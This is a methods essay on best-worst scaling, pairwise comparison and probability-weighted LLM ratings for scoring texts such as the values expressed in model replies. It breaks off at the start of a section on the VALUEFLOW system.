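Jordan Louviere devised the task in 1987 at the University of Alberta because he was curious what he could do with data on people's bottom choices as well as their top ones. Louviere, Flynn and Marley recall in *Best-Worst Scaling* that when a doctoral student, Tulin Erdem, completed the first one and asked how it worked, Louviere told her he had no idea. His first published application, with Adam Finn in 1992, measured public concern about food safety. It found little concern, which helped prevent an expensive advertising campaign to reassure people. Marketing journals then rejected every paper on the method that Louviere and his collaborators sent them in the 1990s.

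The mathematics came from the psychologist Anthony Marley, who in 1968 proposed a model of how people pick the best and worst options in a set. He did not see its potential at the time, but Louviere eventually persuaded him to return to it, and they published the theory together in 2005. Market researchers adopted the method around then, partly because people use rating scales so differently. Julie Lee, Geoff Soutar and Louviere applied it to Schwartz's list of values. The items were the values themselves, so the results measure the priority of each value, not its intensity.

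### Scoring by counting

The simplest way to score a text is to count:

score = (times picked as most − times picked as least) / times shown

If raters see a reply eight times and pick it as most benevolent five times and as least benevolent once, it scores (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. Scores run from −1, for a text always picked as least benevolent, to 1, for one always picked as most benevolent. A reply picked as most benevolent six times and as least benevolent twice in eight showings also scores 0.5. Raters disagreed much more about this second reply, so it is worth keeping both counts as well as the score.

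The score depends on the other texts in the sets. Suppose the reply with five top picks had faced a stronger text, in place of a weaker one, in three of the sets it won. It would then have two top picks and one bottom pick, and its score would fall from 0.5 to 0.125 even though the reply itself was unchanged. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez (2017), in *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity*, explain that the strongest of the other texts should be weak in some of a text's sets and strong in others, so that the share of sets the text wins reflects its own intensity. Researchers can't arrange this because they don't know the intensities in advance, so they rely on random sets.

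Scores based on counts are also coarse. If a text is shown eight times, to one rater each time, its score can change only in steps of 0.125. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez had three people judge each set, which gave 24 judgments per tweet and steps of about 0.04. For comparison, Kiritchenko and Mohammad, who had ten people judge each set, estimated that the smallest difference in sentiment English speakers can reliably perceive is 0.069 on the scale from −1 to 1.

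One person's counts barely distinguish items in the middle of the scale. Louviere, Lings and colleagues (2013), in *An Introduction to the Application of (case 1) Best-Worst Scaling in Marketing*, asked 420 Sydney residents which weekend destinations they were most and least likely to visit. They show one respondent's answers, in which the two middle destinations of six got the same score. They advise caution about individual scores, but the averages over the whole sample were almost linearly related to the estimates from three regression models and explained 86 per cent of the variation in how often people reported visiting each place.

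### The maximum-difference model

Counting works without any theory of how raters choose. The maximum-difference model supplies one, much as the Bradley-Terry model does for pairs. Each text has a latent score *s*, and the probability that a rater picks text *i* as most and text *j* as least is

P(*i* most, *j* least) = exp(*s*<sub>i</sub> − *s*<sub>j</sub>) / the sum of exp(*s*<sub>k</sub> − *s*<sub>l</sub>) over all ordered pairs of different texts *k* and *l* in the set

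Marley, Flynn and Louviere (2008), in *Probabilistic Models of Set-Dependent and Attribute-Level Best-Worst Choice*, write the numerator as a ratio of two positive strengths, which becomes this expression when each strength is exp(*s*). A set of four allows twelve answers. If replies A, B, C and D have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the answers have these probabilities:

| Score of top pick minus score of bottom pick | Answers with this difference | exp(difference) | Probability of each answer |
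|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 20.09 | 45.2% |
| 2 | 2 | 7.39 | 16.6% |
| 1 | 3 | 2.72 | 6.1% |
| −1 | 3 | 0.37 | 0.8% |
| −2 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.3% |
| −3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1% |

Raters should therefore pick A and D together about 45 per cent of the time and reverse them about once in nine hundred tasks.

The same probabilities arise if a rater chooses the best and worst texts independently and starts again whenever both choices are the same text. A text's odds of being chosen as best rise with its score, and its odds of being chosen as worst fall with it. In another version, the rater picks the best text first and then the worst of the rest. Most software packages for best-worst data use this second version, according to *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models* (de Palma and Kilani, 2023). The second version gives A and D a probability of 43 per cent, so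 the choice between the versions rarely matters much.

Scores from the maximum-difference model are in different units from Bradley-Terry scores. With two texts, a gap of 1 means that the stronger text wins 88 per cent of the time under the maximum-difference model and 73 per cent under Bradley-Terry. A researcher who has pairwise scores for some texts and best-worst scores for others therefore cannot combine them directly in one table.

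The model also explains why counting works as well as it does. Each answer adds *s*<sub>i</sub> − *s*<sub>j</sub> to the log-likelihood, minus a term that depends only on which texts were in the set. In the sum over all tasks, each text's score is multiplied by its top picks minus its bottom picks, and the raters' choices affect the result only through these differences. Two studies with the same sets and the same differences therefore give the same latent scores, even if the individual answers differ. But the fitted scores also depend on the sets, which a raw count does not include.

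### Building the sets

Most text studies use 1.5 to 2 sets of four per text, so each text appears in six to eight sets. For a hundred texts, 200 sets give 1,000 pairwise comparisons, and each text can appear with up to 24 of the other 99.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad drew 6,414 random sets of four from 3,207 words and phrases. No two sets contained the same four terms, no term appeared twice in a set, each term appeared in about the same number of sets, and so did each pair of terms. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez were stricter and allowed no pair of tweets to appear in more than one set, because repeating a pair uses up a chance to compare a tweet with a new one. They used 3,402 sets for their 1,701 anger tweets, whereas comparing every pair would have taken about 1.4 million comparisons.

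With few texts, researchers can balance the sets exactly. For example, thirteen texts fit into thirteen sets of four so that each text appears four times and appears with every other text exactly once. Statisticians call this a balanced incomplete block design. Louviere and Lings's team used one for their six destinations, with ten sets of three in which every destination appeared five times and every pair twice. They say balance also has a psychological benefit, because respondents who keep seeing the same item may conclude that the survey is really about that item. For longer lists, they nest one design inside another. In a survey on the quality of marketing journals, they made sets of nine journals and then split each into twelve sets of three.

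The position of each text on the page also needs balancing. Four texts have 24 possible orders, so showing every set in every order is impractical, but some designs put each text in each position equally often. Louviere and colleagues found that order made little difference in their surveys. However, their items were short names, and a rater may well treat the first and last of four long replies differently.

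Sets can be unbalanced in two ways, which need different remedies. The first is that some texts may appear more often than others. This happened in the journal survey because the website randomly assigned respondents to groups of journals, and the groups ended up unequal in size. The researchers corrected for this by weighting the answers. If four versions of a questionnaire have 35, 20, 30 and 15 respondents, the average is 25, and each answer to the last version gets a weight of 25/15, or 1.67. Dividing each text's count by the number of times it was shown has a similar effect. Neither correction adds information about the texts that raters saw least, so their scores remain less certain.

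Uneven rivals are the more serious problem, because weights and division don't correct the error they cause. Under the maximum-difference model, a reply with a latent score of 0 would have an average count score of 0.46 if all its rivals were at −1, and of −0.46 if they were all at 1. Fitting the model to the actual sets corrects for this by accounting for which texts each reply appeared with. As with pairs, this works even for replies that never appeared together. Hollis (2018), in *Scoring best-worst data in unbalanced many-item designs*, notes more generally that a single judgment allows inferences about items outside its set. With random sets and eight showings per text, the counts will usually be close enough for a ranking, but a study that adds new texts halfway through, or pairs texts adaptively, should fit the model.

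### Full rankings and the Plackett-Luce model

A rater can also put all four replies in order. Louviere, Lings and their colleagues suggest building a full ranking by repeating the most-and-least question for the remaining texts. For replies A to D, the rater completes the order by saying whether B or C is more benevolent.

The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model to such rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the strongest text, removes it, picks the strongest of the rest, and so on. For four texts with latent scores *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*,

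P(A, then B, then C, then D) = e<sup>*a*</sup>/(e<sup>*a*</sup> + e<sup>*b*</sup> + e<sup>*c*</sup> + e<sup>*d*</sup>) × e<sup>*b*</sup>/(e<sup>*b*</sup> + e<sup>*c*</sup> + e<sup>*d*</sup>) × e<sup>*c*</sup>/(e<sup>*c*</sup> + e<sup>*d*</sup>)

With scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the three factors are 0.64, 0.67 and 0.73, so raters should produce this order 31 per cent of the time. If all four scores were equal, they would produce it one time in 24, or about 4 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues use the model in VALUEFLOW to score texts for values.

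Each factor obeys Luce's axiom that the odds between two texts don't depend on the other texts in the set, but near-copies break the axiom, as the red and blue buses did. Suppose a reply E tells the woman to buy the watch but spend every Saturday helping at the hospice. Half the raters think that giving time is more benevolent than giving money, and the other half think the reverse, so A and E tie. Now add a paraphrase of A to the set. The half who favour time will rank E first, and the half who favour money will rank it last, below A and its paraphrase, so E never comes second. With equal scores for all three texts, the Plackett-Luce model predicts that E will come first, second and last equally often.

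Fitting the model to these rankings doesn't solve the problem, because the best-fitting scores place E about 0.25 below A even though raters who compared only those two would split evenly. The practical remedy is to keep near-copies out of the same set, which extends Kiritchenko and Mohammad's rule against repeating a term. This matters especially for model replies, because a language model often produces near-copies when it answers the same prompt several times.

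The model also depends on the direction of ranking. A rater could instead start from the bottom and remove the least benevolent reply each time. De Palma and Kilani prove that if a rater's top and bottom choices come from the same underlying ranking, both can obey Luce's axiom only when all the texts are equally strong, so an analyst has to pick a direction. If A is two points ahead of two equal replies, it comes first in 78.7 per cent of rankings built from the top and 82.5 per cent of those built from the bottom. The difference is small, but it is another reason not to read too much into the exact spacing of the scores.

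### Reading load for long replies

*Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* notes that fifty items form 1,225 pairs but need only fifty best-worst tasks. Pairwise studies rarely use every pair, so a fairer comparison for a hundred replies is between 200 best-worst tasks of four replies each and 1,000 pairwise comparisons, or about 20 per reply. Both show which reply ranks higher in 1,000 pairs. If each reply is 300 words long, the pairwise study requires reading 600,000 words and the best-worst study 240,000.

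Even this exaggerates the advantage, because the five pairs from a best-worst task all follow from two picks and so aren't independent. A rater who misreads reply A may get three pairs wrong at once. Some analysts break best-worst answers into their implied pairs and fit an ordinary model for pairs, a method Louviere and colleagues describe. Treating those pairs as independent makes the standard errors too small.

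Counting the possible answers gives a better measure. A choice between two equally likely answers carries one bit of information, and a choice among twelve carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 12, or 3.58 bits. Dividing by the number of texts shows how much a rater's reading can yield at best:

| Task | Texts to read | Pairs settled | Possible answers | Most bits per text read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
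| Best-worst, three texts | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.86 |
| Best-worst, four texts | 4 | 5 | 12 | 0.90 |
| Best-worst, six texts | 6 | 9 | 30 | 0.82 |
| Full ranking, four texts | 4 | 6 | 24 | 1.15 |
| Full ranking, six texts | 6 | 15 | 720 | 1.58 |

By this measure, a best-worst set of four gives about 1.8 times as much information per text as a pair, rather than the 2.5 times suggested by counting pairs. Four is also the best size for a best-worst set. For single words, which take almost no time to read, *Taboo language across the globe* cites research that found six items per set worked best.

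Full rankings look even better, but these figures assume that raters do equally well on every task. *Discrete choice experiments* describes a best-worst task as less demanding than ranking every item, and Louviere and Lings's team argue that people choose extremes more reliably than they order the middle. The extra information in a full ranking comes from those middle choices. Length also matters, because four tweets fit on a screen but four 300-word replies fill more than two printed pages, and a rater who has forgotten the first reply by the end of the fourth will have to reread it or guess. Sets of three are probably better for long replies, because they give a full ranking from two picks and nearly as much information per text as sets of four.

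### One text and many labels

Christ and Amiriparian (2026), in *Training-Free Text Emotion Tagging via LLM-Based Best-Worst Scaling*, gave an LLM one text and several emotions, rather than several texts and one emotion. The LLM picked the emotions that the writer of the text was most and least likely to have felt. The texts were 5,000 Reddit posts that people had labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". For each post, the LLM chose from 24 sets of labels, some with similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, and some with very different ones. Every set included "neutral", so the LLM could always choose no emotion. Random sets gave nearly the same results as these planned ones.

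To score the labels, the method draws an arrow from each label to every label that the LLM judged a better fit. It then simulates a hundred annotators who follow the arrows. Each annotator starts at a random label and, at each step, either stops or moves to a better label. They are more likely to stop at a label that has beaten most of its rivals. The annotator selects the label where they stop and may then select others. A label's final score is the share of simulated annotators who selected it.

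They compared the walks with plain counting on the same LLM choices. Counting was slightly better at ranking posts that people had given a label above posts they hadn't, scoring 0.819 against 0.812 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the counts were much worse estimates of how likely people were to choose a label, off by 0.44 on average against 0.06 for the walks. Every top pick in a set comes with a bottom pick, so count scores average zero, or 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas people gave most posts only one of the 28 labels. A count can show that gratitude fits a post better than grief does without showing that a reader would call the post grateful.

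The reverse design pairs each text with short labels instead of other texts, so it needs much less input. The researchers estimated its input at 13.4 million tokens, compared with 63.1 million for the usual design with sets of six posts. Its accuracy depended on the size of the LLM. With the largest model tested, at 32 billion parameters, the reverse design matched people's labels better than any of the alternatives, but with the 13-billion-parameter model, asking for a direct score for each label worked better.

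The labels could be Schwartz's ten values, which would give a profile of the values a reply expresses most. The profile would not measure how strongly the reply expresses each value, because each label is compared only with the other labels for the same text. Benevolence would rank first for a lukewarm reply that mentions the neighbours' comfort and expresses no other value. If reply A also appealed passionately to the village's custom of looking after its own, benevolence might rank second to tradition, although A supports benevolence far more strongly than the lukewarm reply does.

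## Comparisons against direct ratings: the evidence

A comparison requires reading at least two texts and a direct rating only one, so comparisons are worth using only if they give better scores for the same effort. With human raters they often do, especially when the texts are hard to judge. With LLM judges, direct ratings can do as well or better, but usually only if the researcher uses the probabilities the model assigns to the possible ratings as well as the rating it gives.

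### Human raters

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, scored the same 3,207 words and phrases by best-worst scaling and by direct rating. For the direct ratings, twenty people rated each term from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). This gave 64,140 ratings, which equals the number of best-worst answers if the two picks from a set count as one answer.

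Nobody knows the true positivity of a phrase, so Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the methods on split-half reliability. They randomly divided the answers about each item into two halves, calculated scores from each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. A correlation close to 1 means that the scores depend little on which people answered. A single split could produce a high correlation by chance, so they averaged the results of 100 splits.

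Best-worst scaling reached 0.98 and direct ratings reached 0.95. The difference looks larger when expressed as work. Ratings needed ten answers per term in each half to reach 0.95, while best-worst scaling needed only three. The advantage was greatest with five answers per term or fewer, which is all that many studies of text collect. It also depended on the kind of term:

| Terms | Number | Best-worst scaling | Direct ratings |
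|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 1,621 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with a degree adverb, such as "very" | 724 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Phrases with a modal verb, such as "might" | 418 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Phrases with a negator, such as "never" | 444 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negator, such as "nothing wrong" | 83 | 0.79 | 0.17 |

Some of the drop in the last row is statistical, because correlations shrink when items have similar scores, as mildly positive phrases in a small group probably do. But this affects both methods, and best-worst scaling still reached a correlation of 0.79.

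The study also measured drift by showing raters 180 of the terms twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. The second rating differed from the first 37 per cent of the time, and these changes averaged 1.27 points. Raters changed their answers more often after longer intervals.

However, a best-worst answer takes more reading than a rating. Three best-worst answers per term require reading twelve terms for each term scored, compared with ten for ten ratings. This hardly matters for single words, but reading is most of the work with 300-word replies, so best-worst scaling would no longer save effort on texts that are easy to judge. It would probably still be worth using for texts as difficult as the negated phrases, because even ten ratings per phrase gave unreliable scores.

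In *A Pairwise Comparison Framework for Fast, Flexible, and Reliable Human Coding*, Carlson and Montgomery (2017) used pairwise comparison on longer texts. Online workers compared campaign advertisements on how negative they were, and survey answers on how much fear of immigration they expressed. Like Kiritchenko and Mohammad's wording, the instructions for the advertisements covered both negative and positive cases, so workers picked the more negative of two attacks and the less positive of two advertisements praising a candidate. Workers also had to set aside their own politics and choose the advertisement that other coders would recognise as more negative.

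Licht, Sarkar and colleagues report in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* that the workers' comparisons measured fear of immigration and negativity more reliably than experts' direct ratings did. They calculate a rank correlation between the two sets of scores of 0.77 for fear of immigration and 0.85 for negativity. The workers and experts mostly agreed on the order of the texts, so the choice of scores matters more for conclusions about particular texts, which could differ.

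Direct ratings did as well as comparisons in a study of product reviews. Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Baby Bear*, wanted a method efficient enough for thousands of texts. They first built a ranking by repeated best-worst scaling, in which people sorted Amazon reviews into three groups, then split each group into three twice more, making 27 groups. For 100 of the reviews, they also collected ten ratings each through six rating forms. A simple slider was the fastest form and gave results similar to the best-worst ranking. The slider's average ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with the reviewers' own star ratings.

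Two things help reconcile these results. Averaging ten ratings per review removes most of the differences between raters. One person's slider rating had a reliability of 0.74, and the average of ten had 0.96. The verdict in a product review is also usually explicit, which makes reviews similar to Kiritchenko and Mohammad's single words, for which the two methods were nearly equal. When Han and colleagues used the slider for replies in a conversation, different people's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.3. They didn't try comparisons on those replies, so it is unclear whether comparisons would have done better.

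Model replies that express a value are probably closer to the difficult cases. The reply "If there is something left over, a small donation would be a nice gesture" supports benevolence, but with a condition and a modal verb. People rated phrases of this kind inconsistently.

### An early result with LLM judges

Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024), in *You are an expert annotator*, tested whether LLMs have the same trouble with rating scales as people. They asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, how much joy, anger, fear or sadness tweets expressed. People had already scored the tweets by best-worst scaling, and the model judged the same sets of four. It also rated the tweets on several scales and compared them in pairs. The correlations with the human scores, averaged over the four emotions, were as follows:

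| Task given to GPT-3.5 | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Rate one tweet from 0 to 1, with no description of the scale | 0.15 |
| Rate one tweet from 0 to 10, with the levels described | 0.62 |
| Rate four tweets at once from 0 to 10, with the levels described | 0.66 |
| Compare pairs (200 tweets per emotion only) | 0.77 |
| Best-worst scaling in sets of four | 0.78 |

Rating four tweets at once gave the model the same context as a best-worst set but improved the result only slightly. Most of the advantage of best-worst scaling therefore came from asking the model to choose between tweets instead of rating them. Pairwise comparison did nearly as well but needed about six times as many judgments to score far fewer tweets.

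They also used each set of LLM scores to train a smaller model, which then scored new tweets. The smaller model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.74 when it was trained on best-worst scores, 0.66 when trained on single ratings, and 0.78 when trained on human scores. Using six times as many best-worst sets raised the correlation only from 0.74 to 0.75.

The human scores in this test also came from best-worst scaling, which could favour an LLM doing the same task. Bagdon and colleagues therefore repeated the test on news headlines that people had rated from 0 to 100. When the model judged all six emotions in one prompt, as the original raters had, its direct ratings matched the human scores better than its best-worst scores did for five of the six emotions. The human ratings were mostly near the bottom of the scale, because most headlines express little of any emotion. Best-worst scores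 spread out around the middle even when most texts express little emotion. A method can therefore look more accurate just because its scores have the same distribution as the reference scores.

### Heaping

Bagdon and colleagues used only the number that GPT-3.5 wrote. Licht and colleagues asked whether a researcher could get more from a direct rating than the written number. They used the three political datasets on fear of immigration, negative advertising and grandstanding in congressional hearings, and tested five openly available models from the Llama and Qwen families. The models rated texts from 1 to 9 and made pairwise choices. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to human choices to get reference scores, and tested each method on 100 texts per dataset.

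The plain ratings bunched on a few numbers, a pattern called heaping. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. On scales from 0 to 100, LLMs favour multiples of 5 and 10. One likely cause is that these multiples are more common in the text they learn from. In one large training collection, "25 percent" appears about five million times, while "24 percent" and "26 percent" appear about one million times each.

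Heaping, where scores cluster on a few numbers, makes models disagree because those numbers differ from model to model. Human scores for fear of immigration were distributed symmetrically around the middle of the scale, and none of the models reproduced this distribution.

Pairwise comparison avoids heaping because the model never picks a number. Licht and colleagues report that it gave better measurements than plain ratings, but that treating the ratings differently worked even better.

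### Weighting the scores by probability

Before an LLM writes a number, it assigns a probability to each number it could write. A plain rating keeps only the most probable one. Probability-weighted scoring takes the average of all of them:

score = the sum of *k* × P(*k*) / the sum of P(*k*), for *k* from 1 to 9

The division is there because the model may give some probability to answers that are not on the scale. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for how benevolent three replies are:

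| Reply | P(5) | P(6) | P(7) | Plain rating | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 6 | 6.00 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 6 | 6.35 |
| Third | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 6 | 6.01 |

The plain ratings are identical, but the second reply has a slightly higher weighted score for benevolence than the first. When a model puts almost all its probability on one rating, as with the third reply, the other ratings have too little probability to move the average. This happened so often with Llama-3.3-70B that its weighted scores still bunched at almost the same points as its plain ratings.

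The table below gives results for the largest Qwen model, prompted with five scored examples, and for DeBERTa, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on human comparisons. The first figure in each cell is the rank correlation with the human scores. The figure in brackets is the root mean squared error, which measures the typical distance between a text's predicted and human scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

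| Method | Fear of immigration | Negative advertising | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B, pairwise choices | 0.84 (0.16) | 0.87 (0.19) | 0.56 (0.19) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, weighted 1–9 scores | 0.87 (0.20) | 0.92 (0.17) | 0.66 (0.29) |
| DeBERTa, trained on 2,000 pairs | 0.89 (0.19) | 0.89 (0.19) | 0.73 (0.22) |

Weighted scores ordered the texts better than pairwise choices did on all three datasets. The other models generally gave the same result, or a tie, when the prompt included examples. Human raters' direct ratings, by contrast, come with no probabilities for a researcher to use.

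Ratings compare less well on distances, where the pairwise scores had smaller errors for fear of immigration and grandstanding. Both the pairwise scores and the human reference scores came from a Bradley-Terry model, which probably made their spacing more alike. The smaller errors may therefore reflect the same kind of advantage that best-worst scaling had on the tweets.

Some of an LLM's apparent errors are actually mistakes in the human scores used as the reference. Licht and colleagues took 60 pairs of immigration answers on which the human scores and the LLM's weighted scores strongly disagreed about the order. Four people, two of them from the research team, compared the answers without knowing which answer each method had scored higher. Their majority agreed with the LLM on 41 pairs and with the original human scores on one. The rest were ties or had no majority. The researchers deliberately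 picked extreme cases, so agreement would not favour the LLM by this much on ordinary pairs.

### Right order, wrong distances

A rank correlation uses only the order of the texts, so it can be perfect when the spacing is badly wrong. Suppose five replies have these scores for benevolence:

| Reply | True score | LLM score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.04 |
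| Fourth | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Fifth | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The order is right, so the rank correlation is 1. But the typical error is 0.25, and the gap between the third and fourth replies looks 47 times as large as the gap between the second and third, although the true gaps are equal. Similarly, with the advertisements, Llama-3.3-70B had nearly the same rank correlation as Qwen-2.5-72B (0.90 compared with 0.92) but a larger typical error (0.25 compared with 0.17).

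This matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to know how far a new prompt moved a model's replies, though not to one who only wants to find the most benevolent replies. With the scores above, a change that lifts a reply from 0.25 to 0.50 would barely show, while an equal change from 0.50 to 0.75 would look very large. A set of texts with human scores can help to correct the spacing by showing which LLM score corresponds to which human score, but it can't separate texts to which the LLM gave identical scores.

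### Training a small model on pairs

A researcher with a few thousand human comparisons can use them to train a model that scores one text at a time. During training, the model scores each text in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between the scores into a probability that the text people chose would win. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.29 when the probability is 75 per cent and 1.39 when it is 25 per cent. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty. AI companies train reward models in the same way, from people's choices between chatbot replies.

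After training, the model can place a single text on the scale without further comparisons. DeBERTa trained on 1,000 pairs had rank correlations of 0.83, 0.88 and 0.70 on the three datasets. With 2,000 pairs, it ordered the texts better than the best prompted model on two of the three, despite being roughly a hundredth of the size. On grandstanding, where prompting worked worst, 500 pairs were enough to match the best prompted model. Licht and colleagues also trained DeBERTa to predict the Bradley-Terry scores as numbers, which required more data than training on pairs.

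Training on pairs does not always beat training on ratings directly. Han and colleagues made their pairs from slider ratings by treating the higher-rated text as the winner. On product reviews, the trained model's correlation with the best-worst ranking rose from 0.66 with 500 ratings to 0.73 with 4,000. On conversations, a model trained directly on the ratings did as well as the best model trained on pairs, with a correlation of about 0.3. Pairs made from ratings contain no judgments beyond the ratings, so there was less to gain from training on them.

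### Newer models and costs

Most of these experiments used models that are now old. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) reran seven published studies with GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. They also tested JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for every answer the user offers instead of writing text.

One of the studies, by DiGiuseppe and Flynn, found that different LLMs agree more closely when they compare texts than when they rate them from 0 to 10. The LLMs compared 1,402 people's explanations of how interest rates rise and fall, judging which showed more knowledge. When the study was rerun with three newer models, each model's pairwise scale correlated at about 0.94 with the original scale from GPT-4o. Denney and DiGiuseppe warn that models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

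Direct ratings also worked well in the rerun when there was enough text to average over. The two LLMs rated 18,263 sentences from 18 British party manifestos, and the researchers averaged the ratings for each manifesto. The averages correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with experts' placements on economic and social policy. But each average covered about a thousand sentences, so much of the error in single ratings cancelled out, which would not happen with a reply of a few sentences.

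Probability weighting still helps with newer models. When Qwen3.8-27B rated countries on 53 measures of democracy, weighting raised its average correlation with expert ratings from 0.59 to 0.67, and it raised JEV's from 0.68 to 0.75. The models were given only the countries' names, so this tested their knowledge of the countries rather than how they read a text.

The main difficulty is getting useful probabilities. For GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI returns probabilities for at most the five most likely answers, which leaves out part of a nine-point scale, and returns none when the model reasons before answering. Anthropic returns no probabilities. The available probabilities may also be too extreme to help. When the models judged which of two political parties was further to the right, 74 per cent of GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 16 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B.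 Comparisons are therefore more attractive with closed models and with models that reason, since a Bradley-Terry model can be fitted to the choices alone.

A pairwise study makes about twenty times as many requests as one that rates each text once, but requests are now cheap enough that cost is no longer the deciding factor for a study of ordinary size. At OpenAI's reduced price for jobs that can wait a day, GPT-6 Luna cost 1.2 cents per thousand comparisons of survey answers, so scoring a thousand answers with twenty comparisons each would cost about 24 cents. Rating a thousand manifesto sentences cost about one cent. Longer texts and stronger models would raise both figures.

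The difference in the number of requests grows when a study measures many qualities, because an LLM can rate a text on all of them in one request. For example, measuring Schwartz's ten values separately, with twenty comparisons per value, would take 200 requests for each reply, while a combined rating would take one. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), rating a set of conversations on every feature took 2,400 requests, compared with 32,000 for pairwise comparison. However, the ratings clustered between 5 and 7 out of 10 unless the prompt encouraged the model to use the rest of the scale.

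### From emotion and style to values

The studies described here measured emotion, negativity, style, knowledge and political position. Kim and colleagues compared ratings with rankings for measuring values, but most of the evidence about LLM judges comes from studies of these other qualities.

Heaping very likely carries over to values, because it comes from how LLMs choose numbers, whatever the numbers describe. The same goes for the effect of probability weighting and for the difference between getting the order right and getting the distances right. The accuracy figures are much less likely to carry over, since they varied a lot even between the three political datasets. LLMs did best on the advertisements, which are also the closest match to values because their scale runs from praise to attack. But an attack advertisement is usually openly hostile, while a model's reply may express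 benevolence only through what it recommends.

Models may also agree less on values than on other qualities. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven LLMs directly scored the same texts for a range of qualities. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.85 for sentiment but only 0.32 for integrity. Comparisons would remove only the part of this disagreement that comes from models using the scale differently.

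Some evidence comes from surveys of people's own values. People who rate a list of values often give them nearly the same score because they approve of all of them. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* proposes comparisons as a remedy. These surveys measure how people prioritize different values, so they provide little evidence about how well people or LLMs can judge how strongly a text expresses one value.

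Probability weighting has a further problem on scales that run from opposing a value to supporting it. Suppose a reply praising the village's traditions might be sarcastic, and a model gives a probability of 0.5 to a rating of 2 and 0.5 to a rating of 8. The weighted score is 5, the same as for a reply that never mentions tradition. Pairwise comparison has a similar problem, because the ambiguous reply would beat a neutral one about half the time. Researchers who use weighted scores should therefore keep the full set of probabilities, which would show that the first reply is ambiguous and the second is neutral.

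A trained scorer would need new comparisons for each value. At 2,000 pairs per value, Schwartz's ten values would require 20,000 human choices. If all the training replies concern money and charity, the scorer could also learn to detect donations rather than benevolence, and would then miss the benevolence in a reply about visiting a sick neighbour.

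## VALUEFLOW: scoring model replies against reference texts

Training a scorer takes thousands of human choices for each value. An alternative is to score one collection of texts, keep them as anchor texts, and compare each new text with only a few of them. Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer (2022) tested this approach in educational assessment in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm* and concluded that it estimates reliability correctly and efficiently.

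VALUEFLOW uses the approach to measure how strongly model replies express values. Kim and colleagues at Seoul National University released the paper in February 2026 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. The system includes a database of scored texts and a scorer that uses them as anchors.

### Building the database

The database covers 32 values from four theories. Twelve come from Schwartz (his original ten plus humility and face), and six are moral foundations such as fairness and loyalty. Another seven are duties listed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as gratitude, and the last seven are groups of human rights. For each value, Kim and colleagues gathered up to 10,000 texts from existing research datasets. They first took texts already labeled with the value, then filled the remaining places at random, keeping roughly equal numbers of supporting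 and opposing labels.

Five open LLMs compared the texts in pairs. The prompt defined the value and asked for the text that "more strongly supports" it. For pairs in which one text opposed the value and the other was unrelated to it, the instruction was "you should choose the unrelated one." But the prompt's opening line asked how strongly each text "supports or opposes" the value, which could lead a model to mistake vehemence for support. The prompt also had no rule for pairs in which both texts opposed the value.

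The researchers compared each text with about 30 randomly chosen texts, and each text was also chosen about 30 times for comparison with others. They randomly swapped the order of the two texts in each pair. This made about 300,000 comparisons per value, or 0.6 per cent of the possible pairs. Accuracy levelled off at around 30 repetitions.

Many of these comparisons probably had little to do with the target value. The two datasets for Schwartz's values, ValueNet and ValueEval, contain about 22,000 different texts, or fewer than 2,000 for each of the twelve values. If a pool of 10,000 texts came from these datasets, on average over four fifths of them were labelled with some other value, and in about two thirds of random pairs neither text was labelled with the target value. Some of those texts are still relevant to the target, because neighbouring values overlap, but forced choices between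 two irrelevant texts add noise to the middle of the scale.

The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the choices, which gives each text a raw score *s*, and then rescaled the scores for each value:

database score = 10 × (*s* − average *s*) / (largest distance of any text from the average)

The average text therefore gets 0, and the most extreme text gets 10 or −10. Kim and colleagues found this scaling more stable than stretching the range from the lowest to the highest score or forcing the scores into a bell curve.

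Finally, seven LLMs checked whether each score was plausible. If at least two objected, people saw the text with its score and either confirmed the score or replaced it. The final score in the database was the average of the fitted score and the human one. This correction is cautious, but it can produce a score far from both. For example, if the comparisons put a text at +6 and people put it at −4, its final score is +1.

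### Scoring a reply

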